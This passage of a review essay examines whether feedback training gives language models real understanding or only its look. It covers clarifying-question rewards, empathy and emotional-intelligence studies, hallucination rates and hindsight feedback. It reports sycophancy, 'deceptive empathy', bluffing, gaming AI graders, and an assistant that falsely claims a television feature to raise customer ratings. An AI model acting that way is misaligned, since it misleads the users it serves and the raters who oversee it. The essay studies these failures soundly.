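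Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations that their experiment can't separate. Being asked may make people feel understood, or people may relax when they read a paragraph that matches their choice. To help tell these apart, a study could give some participants a reply personalised from a form they filled in earlier, with no questions in the chat. In either case, the question is useful for the preference but misleads people about the rest of the paragraph.

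Whether feedback training discourages questions may depend on what people are asked to rate. People comparing two single replies may prefer the direct answer, as in the UltraFeedback judgements, but people rating a finished conversation may reward the assistant for having asked questions. Zheng and colleagues' participants were somewhat more satisfied when the assistant had asked questions (5.3 out of 7 against 4.9), even though two thirds of the replies they rated contained a fault. Training on such ratings could teach a model to ask questions that make people feel understood, whether or not the answers matter.

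### Rewarding a question for what it finds out

Prompting alone can make models ask more questions. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions and to show empathy through acknowledgement. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, well above the human rate. κ for these questions doubled to 0.26, but κ for clarifications was no better than chance, so the model was still poor at judging when to ask for clarification. More specific instructions seem to work better. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) gave models a checklist of what each kind of task requires. The models used it to spot missing information, and their success rate on incomplete programming problems rose by about 33 percentage points.

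To train a model to ask well, developers need a reward that distinguishes useful questions from ones that merely look attentive. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

expected quality of the best answer after the user responds − expected quality of the best answer now.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take a painkiller with his heart tablets, and 70% of people who ask this take a kind that is safe with it. A chatbot that doesn't ask which tablets he takes does best by saying yes, and will be right 70% of the time. If it asks and knows the interactions, it will always be right, so the question has a value of 0.3, the increase in the chance of a right answer. Asking how long he has been worried may make him feel understood, but has no value by this measure if the answer can't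 change the advice.

Annotators can estimate the value of a clarifying question if they see what it leads to. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a method in which annotators compare a clarifying question with a direct answer only after seeing the final answer each produces. If the two do equally well, the direct answer wins, so the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

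Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, automate the process. They removed essential facts from exam questions, kept a list of what was missing, and used the questions both to train models and to build a test called AskBench. During training, another language model played the user and checked each message against the list. At every turn before the last, the reward was:

| What the model does | Reward |
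|---|---|
| Answers already | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing facts | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |

On the last turn, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and another question lost 2. Suppose a user asks, "Can I take two more painkillers?", and the list contains the drug, the number of tablets already taken and the period over which they were taken. Asking "How are you coping with the pain?" would lose 0.8 points, however kind it sounded, while asking about all three facts would earn 1 point.

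Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way raised its accuracy on AskBench's incomplete questions from 33% to 62%. The share of conversations in which it obtained every missing fact before answering rose from 21% to 68%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a generally much stronger model, answered correctly 57% of the time but obtained all the missing facts in only 12% of conversations.

Better questions probably don't explain all of this improvement, because the trained model also rose from 65% to 94% on complete medical exam questions, where it had no need to ask anything. On a separate test, however, it answered only 62.5% of clear requests directly, while the original model had answered all of them directly. The 62.5% figure is rough, because scores on this part of the test move in steps of one eighth, which suggests that it included very few clear requests. A version trained to correct users' false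 claims was thorough but often kept asking questions after it had all the information it needed.

M R and colleagues used a similar reward for a different task. They removed up to 15 details from long descriptions of photographs and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user. Its reward was

number of hidden details in its final description / number of details hidden.

When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. With no questions allowed, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the original 14.8%, so the improvement came from asking questions, not from guessing better.

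The benefit carried over to real people, which AskBench did not test. In a preregistered study, 76 participants each described a series of pictures to the assistant and answered its questions for as long as they wished. The assistant then wrote a description for an image generator. The trained assistant's description improved on the participant's own by twice as much as the original model's did, measured by similarity to a full description of the picture. People answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture with the trained assistant, compared with 4.90 with the original model, and finished sooner. However, the trained assistant's questions were longer, and people read and wrote more words overall.

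The researchers compared the results with a known picture, so this improvement does not depend on how understood people felt. But a person looking at a picture can answer almost any question about it, while someone choosing a flat may not know what they want. Both projects also relied on facts that the researchers had removed, and in an ordinary conversation nobody has a list of what the user forgot to mention.

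The trained models were also less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When M R and colleagues let them choose how many to ask, the models usually asked fewer questions than there were details to recover, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. They had not chosen the number of questions during training, so they had no practice in judging whether they knew enough. Training that includes this decision may help. With a method called *CLEAT* (2026), a model asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases. Models using other methods sometimes asked at a similar rate but were much worse at judging whether to ask, so the number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of whether it asks well.

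Some questions fail because the user can't answer them. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and say what they wanted in ten respects, such as neckline and material. Every participant needed examples or an explanation before they could answer at least one question. In a larger test with simulated shoppers who had the same difficulty, GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions. None of the five models tested helped shoppers find the right item more than 56% of the time, partly because the models did too little to teach shoppers what to look for. The man with the heart tablets may not know whether they are a blood thinner, but he can read out the name on the box if the chatbot asks for it.

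## Does a reply that makes people feel understood show that the model understood them?

Zheng and colleagues could check each of their assistant's replies against a written list of requirements, but emotional support has no such list. Only the person asking for support knows what they feel, and a reply may comfort them even if it doesn't match those feelings.

### Rated empathy, feeling heard and empathic accuracy

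Studies of empathy in chatbots measure three things. Rated empathy is an outside judge's opinion of how empathic a reply is. Feeling heard is the recipient's sense that someone has understood, validated and valued them. Empathic accuracy is how closely a guess at someone's thoughts or feelings matches what that person reports.

Suppose a chatbot tells the man with toothache that his pain sounds exhausting and that anyone would dread the night ahead. He may feel heard, and a stranger may find the reply compassionate. But if the man is afraid that eight tablets have already harmed his liver, the chatbot has misread him.

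The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed the usual way of measuring empathic accuracy around 1990. They film two people talking. Each person then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. The other person watches the recording, paused at those points, and guesses what the first person wrote. Judges give a guess 0 points if it misses, 1 if it is close and 2 if it matches, and divide the total by the highest possible score.

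The first two measures can disagree even about the same conversation. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares support seekers' own reports of feeling understood, accepted and cared for with outside judges' ratings. Agreement beyond chance (κ) was 0.33 for crowd workers and 0.11 for trained experts. Most support seekers chose 5, 6 or 7 on the scale, which left little variation for the judges to match. Still, expert ratings are evidently a poor substitute for asking the support seekers themselves.

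### What outside judges prefer

Outside judges usually rate models' replies as more empathic than people's. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments on this with 556 participants. The researchers wrote ten first-person accounts, half about good experiences and half about bad ones, and collected replies from GPT-4 and from people. For each account, participants read one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person, scored both for compassion from 1 to 5, and chose the better one.

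In the first two experiments, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten crowd workers. In the other two, they came from five volunteers trained to answer a crisis line in Toronto. The average scores were:

| Experiment | Human writers | Did readers know who wrote what? | GPT-4 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crowd workers | No | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| 2 | Crowd workers | Half of them | 4.06 | 3.60 |
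| 3 | Crisis responders | Half of them | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| 4 | Crisis responders | Yes | 3.91 | 3.41 |

The model still led when readers knew who had written a reply, but by less. In the third experiment, its lead was 0.83 points among readers who didn't know and 0.38 among those who did. Its lead was also larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

In the last experiment, participants also rated how caring, validating and understanding each reply was. GPT-4 led by 0.55 points on caring, 0.30 on validation and 0.24 on understanding, the quality that matters most here. Even the understanding rating covered things a reader can see in a reply, such as a paraphrase of the account or a question about it.

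The crisis responders were used to telephone calls, and outside raters found their written replies no more compassionate than the crowd workers'. A larger problem is that the researchers wrote the accounts themselves. No real person had lived through the experience described, so nobody could say whether a reply showed an accurate understanding of it.

The preference for AI replies is well established. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which all 19 effects favoured AI, by an average of about half a standard deviation. Most medical studies show the same preference. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* found eight that measured empathy, and only one showed no clear difference. In the best-known study, clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to patients empathetic,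 against 4.6% of physicians' answers. But ChatGPT's answers were much longer, and the physicians were answering questions on a public forum.

### Feeling heard by a machine

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that recipients reported feeling more heard after messages from an AI than after messages from humans. The AI was also better at detecting emotions, so greater accuracy of one kind accompanied the stronger feeling of being heard.

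This is some evidence that the comfort came from being understood, but both results are averages, so the people who felt most heard may not have been the ones whose emotions the AI identified correctly. The AI also gave fewer practical suggestions than the human responders, and Yin and colleagues think such suggestions do less to make people feel heard. People might therefore have preferred the AI's messages even if it had been no better at detecting emotions.

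Recipients felt less heard when they believed that a message came from an AI. When the researchers labelled every message correctly, people felt about equally heard by both sources. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* isolates the effect of the label by giving people the same advice labelled with different sources. When people thought the advice came from an AI, they rated it 0.27 standard deviations less empathic and 0.28 less reliable, but just as easy to understand. They were therefore responding partly to what they believed about its author.

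Many people choose empathy from a human over an AI even if they expect less from the reply. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht gave participants this choice in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026). In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) about the work, Wenger says that people felt more heard, cared for and validated by AI replies but still preferred empathy from humans. Some participants wanted empathy from the AI, but frequent AI users were no more inclined to choose it.

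The human replies came from strangers, so an existing friendship can't explain the preference. People may also want company or concern as well as an accurate reply, so the preference doesn't show that they thought the AI had misunderstood them.

### A formula that people like

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that models score well because they use a well-liked template. They defined ten tactics that people use in empathic messages, including paraphrasing, validating feelings, giving advice, asking questions and describing their own similar experience. Annotators marked these tactics in 290 human replies and 303 replies from three models, all written to people seeking support on Reddit.

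The models' replies tended to follow the same order. They might open with "I'm so sorry to hear that", then paraphrase the person's message and validate their feelings. Advice and information followed, alternating with more validation or encouragement. This template matched 83 to 90% of each model's replies, but 40% of the human ones. In a second study, with newer models and popular Reddit comments, it matched 60 to 83% of model replies and 6% of human comments.

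The researchers developed the template on data from the first study, so the second study is a fairer test of how formulaic the models are. But that study exaggerates the contrast with people in one respect, because the template doesn't include personal experience, which appeared in 68% of the Reddit comments.

In the first study, at least 97% of each model's replies included a paraphrase, which the researchers define as restating something to demonstrate understanding. Depending on the model, 1% to 11% included a question. The models nearly always displayed understanding but rarely asked for more information. GPT-3.5 did much the same in Shaikh and colleagues' emotional-support conversations.

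A reply can follow a formula and still be right. The paraphrase has to fit the message, and a nurse who greets every patient the same way may understand each of them well. But restating a message takes less insight than working out what it leaves unsaid. A chatbot following the template could tell the man with toothache that he is in pain and worried without having worked out what he is worried about.

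Formulaic replies may become more obvious in a longer conversation. In *MATE* (2025), 29 Korean participants each exchanged 33 messages with a model, and the researchers identified a formulaic tone and generic validation as the model's two main failures. In most rating studies, readers see a single reply, so they have less chance to notice repetition.

### High marks for emotional intelligence

Models also do well on emotional intelligence tests that have right answers. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five published tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 (*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, 2025). The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in earlier validation studies.

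Two of the tests are about identifying what someone feels. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The other three tests are about handling an emotion, for instance when a colleague cries about losing his job and you have a meeting in ten minutes. The models led on all five tests, by 18 to 30 percentage points.

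The models could have seen some of the questions in training, since the full lists for three of the five tests are online. But they also did much better than people on the other two, whose questions are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new versions of all five tests. People found these about as hard overall as the originals, though some were much easier and others much harder. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

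The tests measure knowledge of what people usually feel and what usually helps. The correct answers come from experts' judgement or theories of emotion and conflict, because Alfonso is fictional and nobody can ask him. A real Alfonso might miss his supervisor, perhaps because they had worked together for years. A model that knew only the usual reaction would misread him but still answer the test correctly.

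Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are more ambiguous than their tests and that the tests reflect Western expectations. They also suggest that AI can deliver its best emotional performance in every interaction. Multiple-choice tests are weak evidence for this because the instructions tell the model to look for the right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models likewise kept most of their scores on standard tests but made more errors when talking to users.

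### Guesses checked against the author

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, came closer to measuring empathic accuracy. They collected 729 posts from 123 social media users, who marked which of 27 emotions, or "neutral", each of their posts expressed. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tried to identify the emotions, as did six people for each post. Three of the six shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these.

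The researchers scored the guesses in two ways. Precision is the share of guessed emotions that the author had also marked, and recall is the share of the author's emotions that the guesser found. They combined these in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an author marked fear and disappointment, and a model guessed fear, sadness and anger. Its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.40. The averages across emotions were:

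| Guesser | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The models found more of the emotions that authors reported than people did, but they still missed half and were no more precise. Part of their lead may come from the researchers' use of majority votes. The models agreed with one another more often than people did, so fewer of their guesses would have been outvoted. People similar to the author did at least as well as the models on grief, sadness and curiosity.

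These scores are far lower than the 81% in Schlegel and colleagues' tests. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since choosing from 27 emotions is harder than choosing from five. But a story written for a test includes the clues needed to answer it, whereas a real post may not. The labels people gave their own posts are also imperfect, because people were judging what a post expressed, sometimes many months after writing it. And a post written for followers may reveal less than a message written to get help.

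### A chatbot on the therapists' scale

Therapy sessions give a chatbot more chances to learn about someone. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues had a chatbot give one session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) to each of 65 young adults with mild or moderate distress. CBT helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that the participants were university students with problems such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations. Each session lasted 30 minutes, and a second model signalled when the chatbot should move to the next phase.

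Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which researchers also use for human therapists. The maximum is 66 points, and 40 counts as competent. The chatbot scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. After an adjustment for comparison, its average was 38.1, against 40.3 for the therapists in earlier studies.

Overall, the therapists led by 0.30 standard deviations. In the six studies of high methodological quality, the difference was only 0.08 and not statistically significant. In the five of medium quality, the chatbot led by 0.52. The therapists' overall lead must therefore come mainly from the remaining, weaker studies.

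The chatbot's scores on individual skills are more informative than its total score. It scored higher than therapists on general skills, such as conveying empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively. It had more difficulty identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them to their own insights and adapting the treatment to them. These skills depend in large part on understanding the particular person, but also on technique, since a therapist can recognise a harmful belief and still fail to change it.

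The graduate students knew they were scoring a chatbot and worked only from text, although the scale's developers designed it for recordings. The therapists in earlier studies also had different clients and raters. Herbener warns that showing skill in a transcript is not the same as helping someone, and that scales for chatbots may need to account for sycophancy, because good therapy often challenges a client's beliefs.

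Other comparisons disagree about whether human therapists or AI score higher. Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) describes a study in which an experienced psychiatrist consistently outscored ChatGPT at therapy by text. Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026) reports the opposite result in a trial with 227 participants and six licensed therapists. Limbic, a company that makes mental-health AI, designed that trial, but the clinicians who scored the transcripts did not know which were the AI's. Neither study settles the question, because one psychiatrist or six therapists can't represent the whole profession and the results also depend on the chatbot.

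### Pretence, comfort and accuracy

The psychologist Sherry Turkle regards a chatbot's sympathy as "pretend empathy". *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) reports that she worries people come to believe the machine is alive and cares about them. The psychologist Anat Perry places more weight on effort. As Wenger explains Perry's argument, people who empathise put emotional energy into someone, which shows that the person matters to them. A machine's reply can't show this because it takes the machine no such effort.

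Researchers at Brown University raised a similar objection in 2025 after studying chatbots acting as counsellors. They used the term "deceptive empathy" for phrases such as "I understand" that create a false sense of connection. They listed failure to adapt to the person's circumstances as a separate problem. The group's 2024 paper, *Therapy as an NLP Task*, had warned against attributing human-like subjectivity to language models.

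These objections are about caring, so better emotion recognition would not answer them. But even among people, the empathy someone expresses may not match what they feel. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) finds no relation between how empathic people say they are and how well they express empathy, though another language model judged how well they expressed it.

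A Penn State result also complicates Perry's argument: participants rated the AI's replies as showing more effort than the human ones. Perhaps they judged effort by how thorough a reply looked, or rated the reply as if a person had written it. In either case, a model can produce even the appearance of effort, which Perry values as a sign of caring. But effort was more closely tied to perceived empathy for human writers than for the AI, so participants did not treat the two sources alike.

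Others argue that feeling heard is valuable in itself. Cameron, who led the Penn State work with Wenger, thinks researchers should take recipients seriously when they say AI empathy helps them. Wenger adds that an AI may be most useful when no human is available. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a clinical trial in which a therapy chatbot seemed to reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. But Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that other studies have found social behaviour from AI unfulfilling or inappropriate.

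Comforting replies can also harm people without their noticing. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated sycophantic advice highly and became less willing to repair a conflict. Feeling heard may help someone who is lonely but mislead someone who needs to hear that they are wrong.

A third argument is that a model must understand people to some extent to make them feel understood, because convincing empathy requires some accurate reading of the person. Yin and colleagues' results fit this view. Common sense also supports it, since a reply about bereavement would not comfort someone with toothache. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers replies to the wrong question, the workers recognised them as irrelevant.

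However, a reply may need only a shallow understanding of the person to make them feel understood. Changing the label on a message changes how empathic it seems without changing how well its writer understood the person. The template requires little beyond what the person has already written. Herbener and colleagues' chatbot conveyed empathy better than therapists did but struggled to identify the beliefs behind a person's distress. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional-support conversations, concludes that models reproduce the form of empathic behaviour more faithfully than its function.

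So a convincing reply is decent evidence that a model has followed what someone said, but much weaker evidence that it has worked out what they left unsaid, which may matter more in emotional support.

### What feedback training contributes

Few of these studies compare a model before and after feedback training, so most can show whether finished models seem more understanding than they are, but not whether feedback caused the gap. Models also learn sympathetic phrases from human text. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, the tactics people used most were also the ones models used most, with rank correlations of at least 0.94.

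In *Kardia-R1*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained models to name a user's emotion before replying. In the training conversations, GPT-4o played users based on 671 real online profiles. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning in which another language model judged the replies against explicit criteria. With four starting models, this method produced better emotion recognition and higher empathy scores than methods that relied on a reward model.

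Accuracy and the appearance of empathy therefore went together in this comparison. But comparing two kinds of reward can't show whether either made a model better or worse than it was before. Yuan and colleagues were also testing their own method against its rivals. The users were simulated, so the correct emotion was one assigned to a character.

Feedback may also change what a model prioritizes. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a model that sets weighted priorities for each reply. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave the most weight to cognitive empathy, whatever the user's emotion. After preference training, it gave the most weight to affective empathy until around the eighth turn of a conversation, when cognitive empathy overtook it. It also varied its priorities more, giving affective empathy more weight when users expressed negative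 emotions.

This could mean that the training rewarded early comfort over early understanding, or equally that the model had learned that upset people may need reassurance before they want an analysis. The priorities describe what the model tried to do, so they can't show whether it understood users more or less accurately.

Researchers could test this by asking people to write to a model about something that troubles them and to record privately what they feel and want. Versions of the model from before and after feedback training would each write a reply and, separately, guess what the person had recorded. If people felt more heard by the later version but its guesses were no better, the training would have made the model seem more understanding without improving its understanding.

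## Can feedback training build understanding as well as the look of it?

Feedback training helped turn language models into assistants that most people could use, and some of that improvement was real competence. A model that has only learned to predict text may have abilities that users can't reach. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more requests for stories about other characters. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 on example answers and then on people's judgements, wrote the story.

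### Gains and losses in early models

Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model is very unlikely to have stored more knowledge, so raters probably preferred it mainly because it did what they had asked.

InstructGPT also became more accurate where raters could check its answers. In tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from a text the user supplies, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Some of this improvement may have come from the example answers it was trained on before any feedback.

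InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and on translation from French into English, although raters liked its answers far more. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning reduced these losses without making raters like the answers less.

InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed some to experts. GPT-3 accepted the premise too, but its answer, about enlightenment and smelly feet, would not have convinced anyone. The researchers suspect InstructGPT made this mistake because too few of its training questions contained a false premise.

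OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's exam results before and after feedback training. On multiple-choice questions, the model averaged 73.7% after pretraining, when it had only learned to predict text, and 74.0% after feedback training. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. But multiple-choice exams suit a model that predicts text, because it only has to pick a letter. The comparison misses any gain in following instructions or explaining an answer.

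GPT-4's results did change on two other tests. It became much better at rejecting popular falsehoods, although OpenAI had not checked whether its later training data contained questions from that test. It also became less well calibrated, meaning that its confidence in an answer matched its chance of being right less closely.

### Selecting an ability or adding one

The exam results fit the view that feedback training mainly selects among abilities a model already has. Lambert calls a version of this view the elicitation theory and compares the pretrained model to a Formula 1 chassis, which a team keeps all season while improving the car. For example, developers raised a small open model's average benchmark score from 35 to 48 while changing little except the training after pretraining.

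According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model gets almost all of its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use. Lambert rejects this because models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems straight after pretraining can learn to reason at length and then do better on a range of reasoning tests.

Feedback training can make a model much more competent even if it only selects among replies the model could already give. The formula behind the amplification theorem seems to describe this kind of selection, since a reply with no chance of appearing before training has none afterwards. But a user usually gets one answer, so a model that was right in 10% of attempts and is now right in 90% has become better at the task. With β = 1, this change requires correct answers to score about 4.4 points more than incorrect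 ones.

Selection can also produce solutions that a model practically never found before, by making the model more reliable at steps it could already do. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training makes each step 90% reliable, the model will succeed about 12% of the time.

Researchers look for new abilities by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A model that is right one time in ten already has a pass@32 of 97%, so getting better at selecting among the answers it can already produce would raise its pass@1 a lot and its pass@32 very little. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes applying reinforcement learning to a model partway through pretraining. Both pass@1 and pass@32 rose, which the researchers interpret as an expansion of what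 the model could do.

This is evidence against pure selection, but it isn't conclusive. A solution that the model finds once in 10,000 attempts would almost never appear in 32, so the model may already have had the ability. Models with a higher pass@k before the reinforcement learning also had a higher pass@k afterwards. The experiment was on mathematics, so it doesn't show that people's ratings can extend a model's abilities.

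Imitation complicates these comparisons because it can reduce competence before any feedback begins. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 100,000 example answers. Its score on competition mathematics fell from 14.0 to 10.1, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 33.0 to 23.1. When they used reinforcement learning to reward answers similar in meaning to the same examples, those scores barely changed, at 13.8 and 32.7. Imitation raised the programming score from 37.2 to 44.5, more than reinforcement learning did. Someone comparing a pretrained model with a finished assistant could therefore mistake the effects of imitation, good or bad, for effects of feedback.

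### Where reasoning ability comes from now

Feedback training made models less likely to give unwanted replies, but the models still struggled with complex mathematics and programming. Developers therefore added a training stage with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check of the answer replaces the reward model. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the pretraining time. According to Lambert, this share is growing, and the elicitation theory now fits light training better than the heavy training behind leading models.

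Current models' results in mathematics and software show real competence. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), for instance, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads a test of scientific research tasks. But such results don't show that human ratings taught the models to do the work, since pretraining and verifiable rewards could account for most of their competence.

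Verifiable rewards work only where a program can check the result. A program can compare the dose for the man with toothache with the daily limit, but it cannot easily check whether he will follow the explanation or whether the reply addressed his fear. Rewards for advice, explanation and emotional support still depend on a person's judgement, or on a model standing in for a person, like the simulated users whose mood supplied the reward in RLVER.

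A model can be strong at checkable problems and still be weak at working out what a person wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews new models, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's impression, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do to make the new models pleasant to work with.

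### How often models guess

A model that invents an answer instead of admitting ignorance displays knowledge it doesn't have. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, measures this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + admissions of not knowing).

The rate excludes correct answers, so it estimates how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. In November 2026, it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October figures of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

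The rate also varies between models from the same company. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Training a capable model therefore doesn't have to produce frequent guessing.

A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, while another answers only 10 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest. About 28% of the first model's answers will be wrong, and about 26% of the second's. A reader has almost the same reason to doubt an answer from either model, but the first model is far more useful.

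A model's hallucination rate also depends on how hallucination is defined. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at 51%, so it and OpenAI must be measuring different things.

The rate also doesn't show why a model guesses. Some wrong answers are honest mistakes, which the model would rate as probably correct, and only its own estimate of its chances could separate these from bluffs. Feedback may encourage bluffing if raters prefer an answer over "I don't know", but a verifiable reward can too. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". To find the cause, a developer would have to measure the rate before and after each training stage.

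### Feedback after the consequences

Customers in Liang and colleagues' imaginary shop rated the assistant before they knew whether the product met their needs. Their ratings depended on

the sum of P(outcome | what the customer believes) × value of that outcome.

The assistant can raise this sum by changing what the customer believes. Suppose it falsely says that a television has an 8K screen, and the customer is 90% sure this is true. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the customer expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest assistant says that no television in the shop has one, so the customer buys nothing and expects 0, which is less than the false answer produces.

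Hindsight feedback rates an answer by what happens next instead of by what the customer believes. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate the purchase and its result, and showed both to the rater before asking for a judgement. The television turns out to lack the feature, so the false answer scores −1 and the honest one scores higher. The simulation can even come from the assistant's own model of the world, as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. In that case, misleading the customer can't improve the simulated outcome.

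The same idea applies within a conversation when annotators judge a clarifying question by the answer it leads to.

The researchers trained one version of Llama-3-8B on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, with language models playing the customers. They then recruited 200 people to shop with the help of the two assistants. The average results were:

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
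|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. A company that looked only at the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that served its customers better.

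The benefits partly carried over to other tasks. On tests of whether models make up information, average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.50 after training with hindsight feedback, and 0.43 after training with immediate feedback. Sycophancy hardly changed.

The experiment made hindsight unusually easy, because a table immediately showed whether a product had the required feature. Participants also shopped for needs the researchers had assigned and read answers prepared in advance. Those who bought nothing got no further information, so their second rating couldn't reveal that an assistant had wrongly discouraged them from buying a suitable product.

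Hindsight feedback removes a reason to deceive the rater, but real consequences can be slow or misleading. The man with toothache might take two more tablets, feel fine the next morning and give the dangerous advice a thumbs-up. A simulated outcome could avoid that problem, but only if the simulator correctly predicts what too much paracetamol does.

### Scoring substance apart from manner

A rubric divides a judgement into separate criteria. For the man with toothache, the criteria might be whether the reply gives the right limit, tells him not to take more, suggests a safe next step and responds to his fear. A grader scores each criterion, and a formula combines the scores into a reward.

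How the scores are combined matters as much as the criteria. If the right dose earns two points, and sympathy, clarity and reassurance earn one each, a warm reply with the wrong dose can outscore a plain correct one by three points to two. Setting the total to zero when the dose is wrong prevents this, while still letting sympathy raise the score of a correct reply.

OpenAI used an early form of this method to train GPT-4. A GPT-4 classifier used a human-written rubric to classify each reply, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, a harmful answer or a safe answer. Training rewarded refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. The finished model complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 was a different model and had other safety training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rubric alone.

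Rubrics are also common in testing. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes GDP.pdf, a test that asks questions about professional documents and grades the answers against 1,275 criteria written by experts. A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 33.2%.

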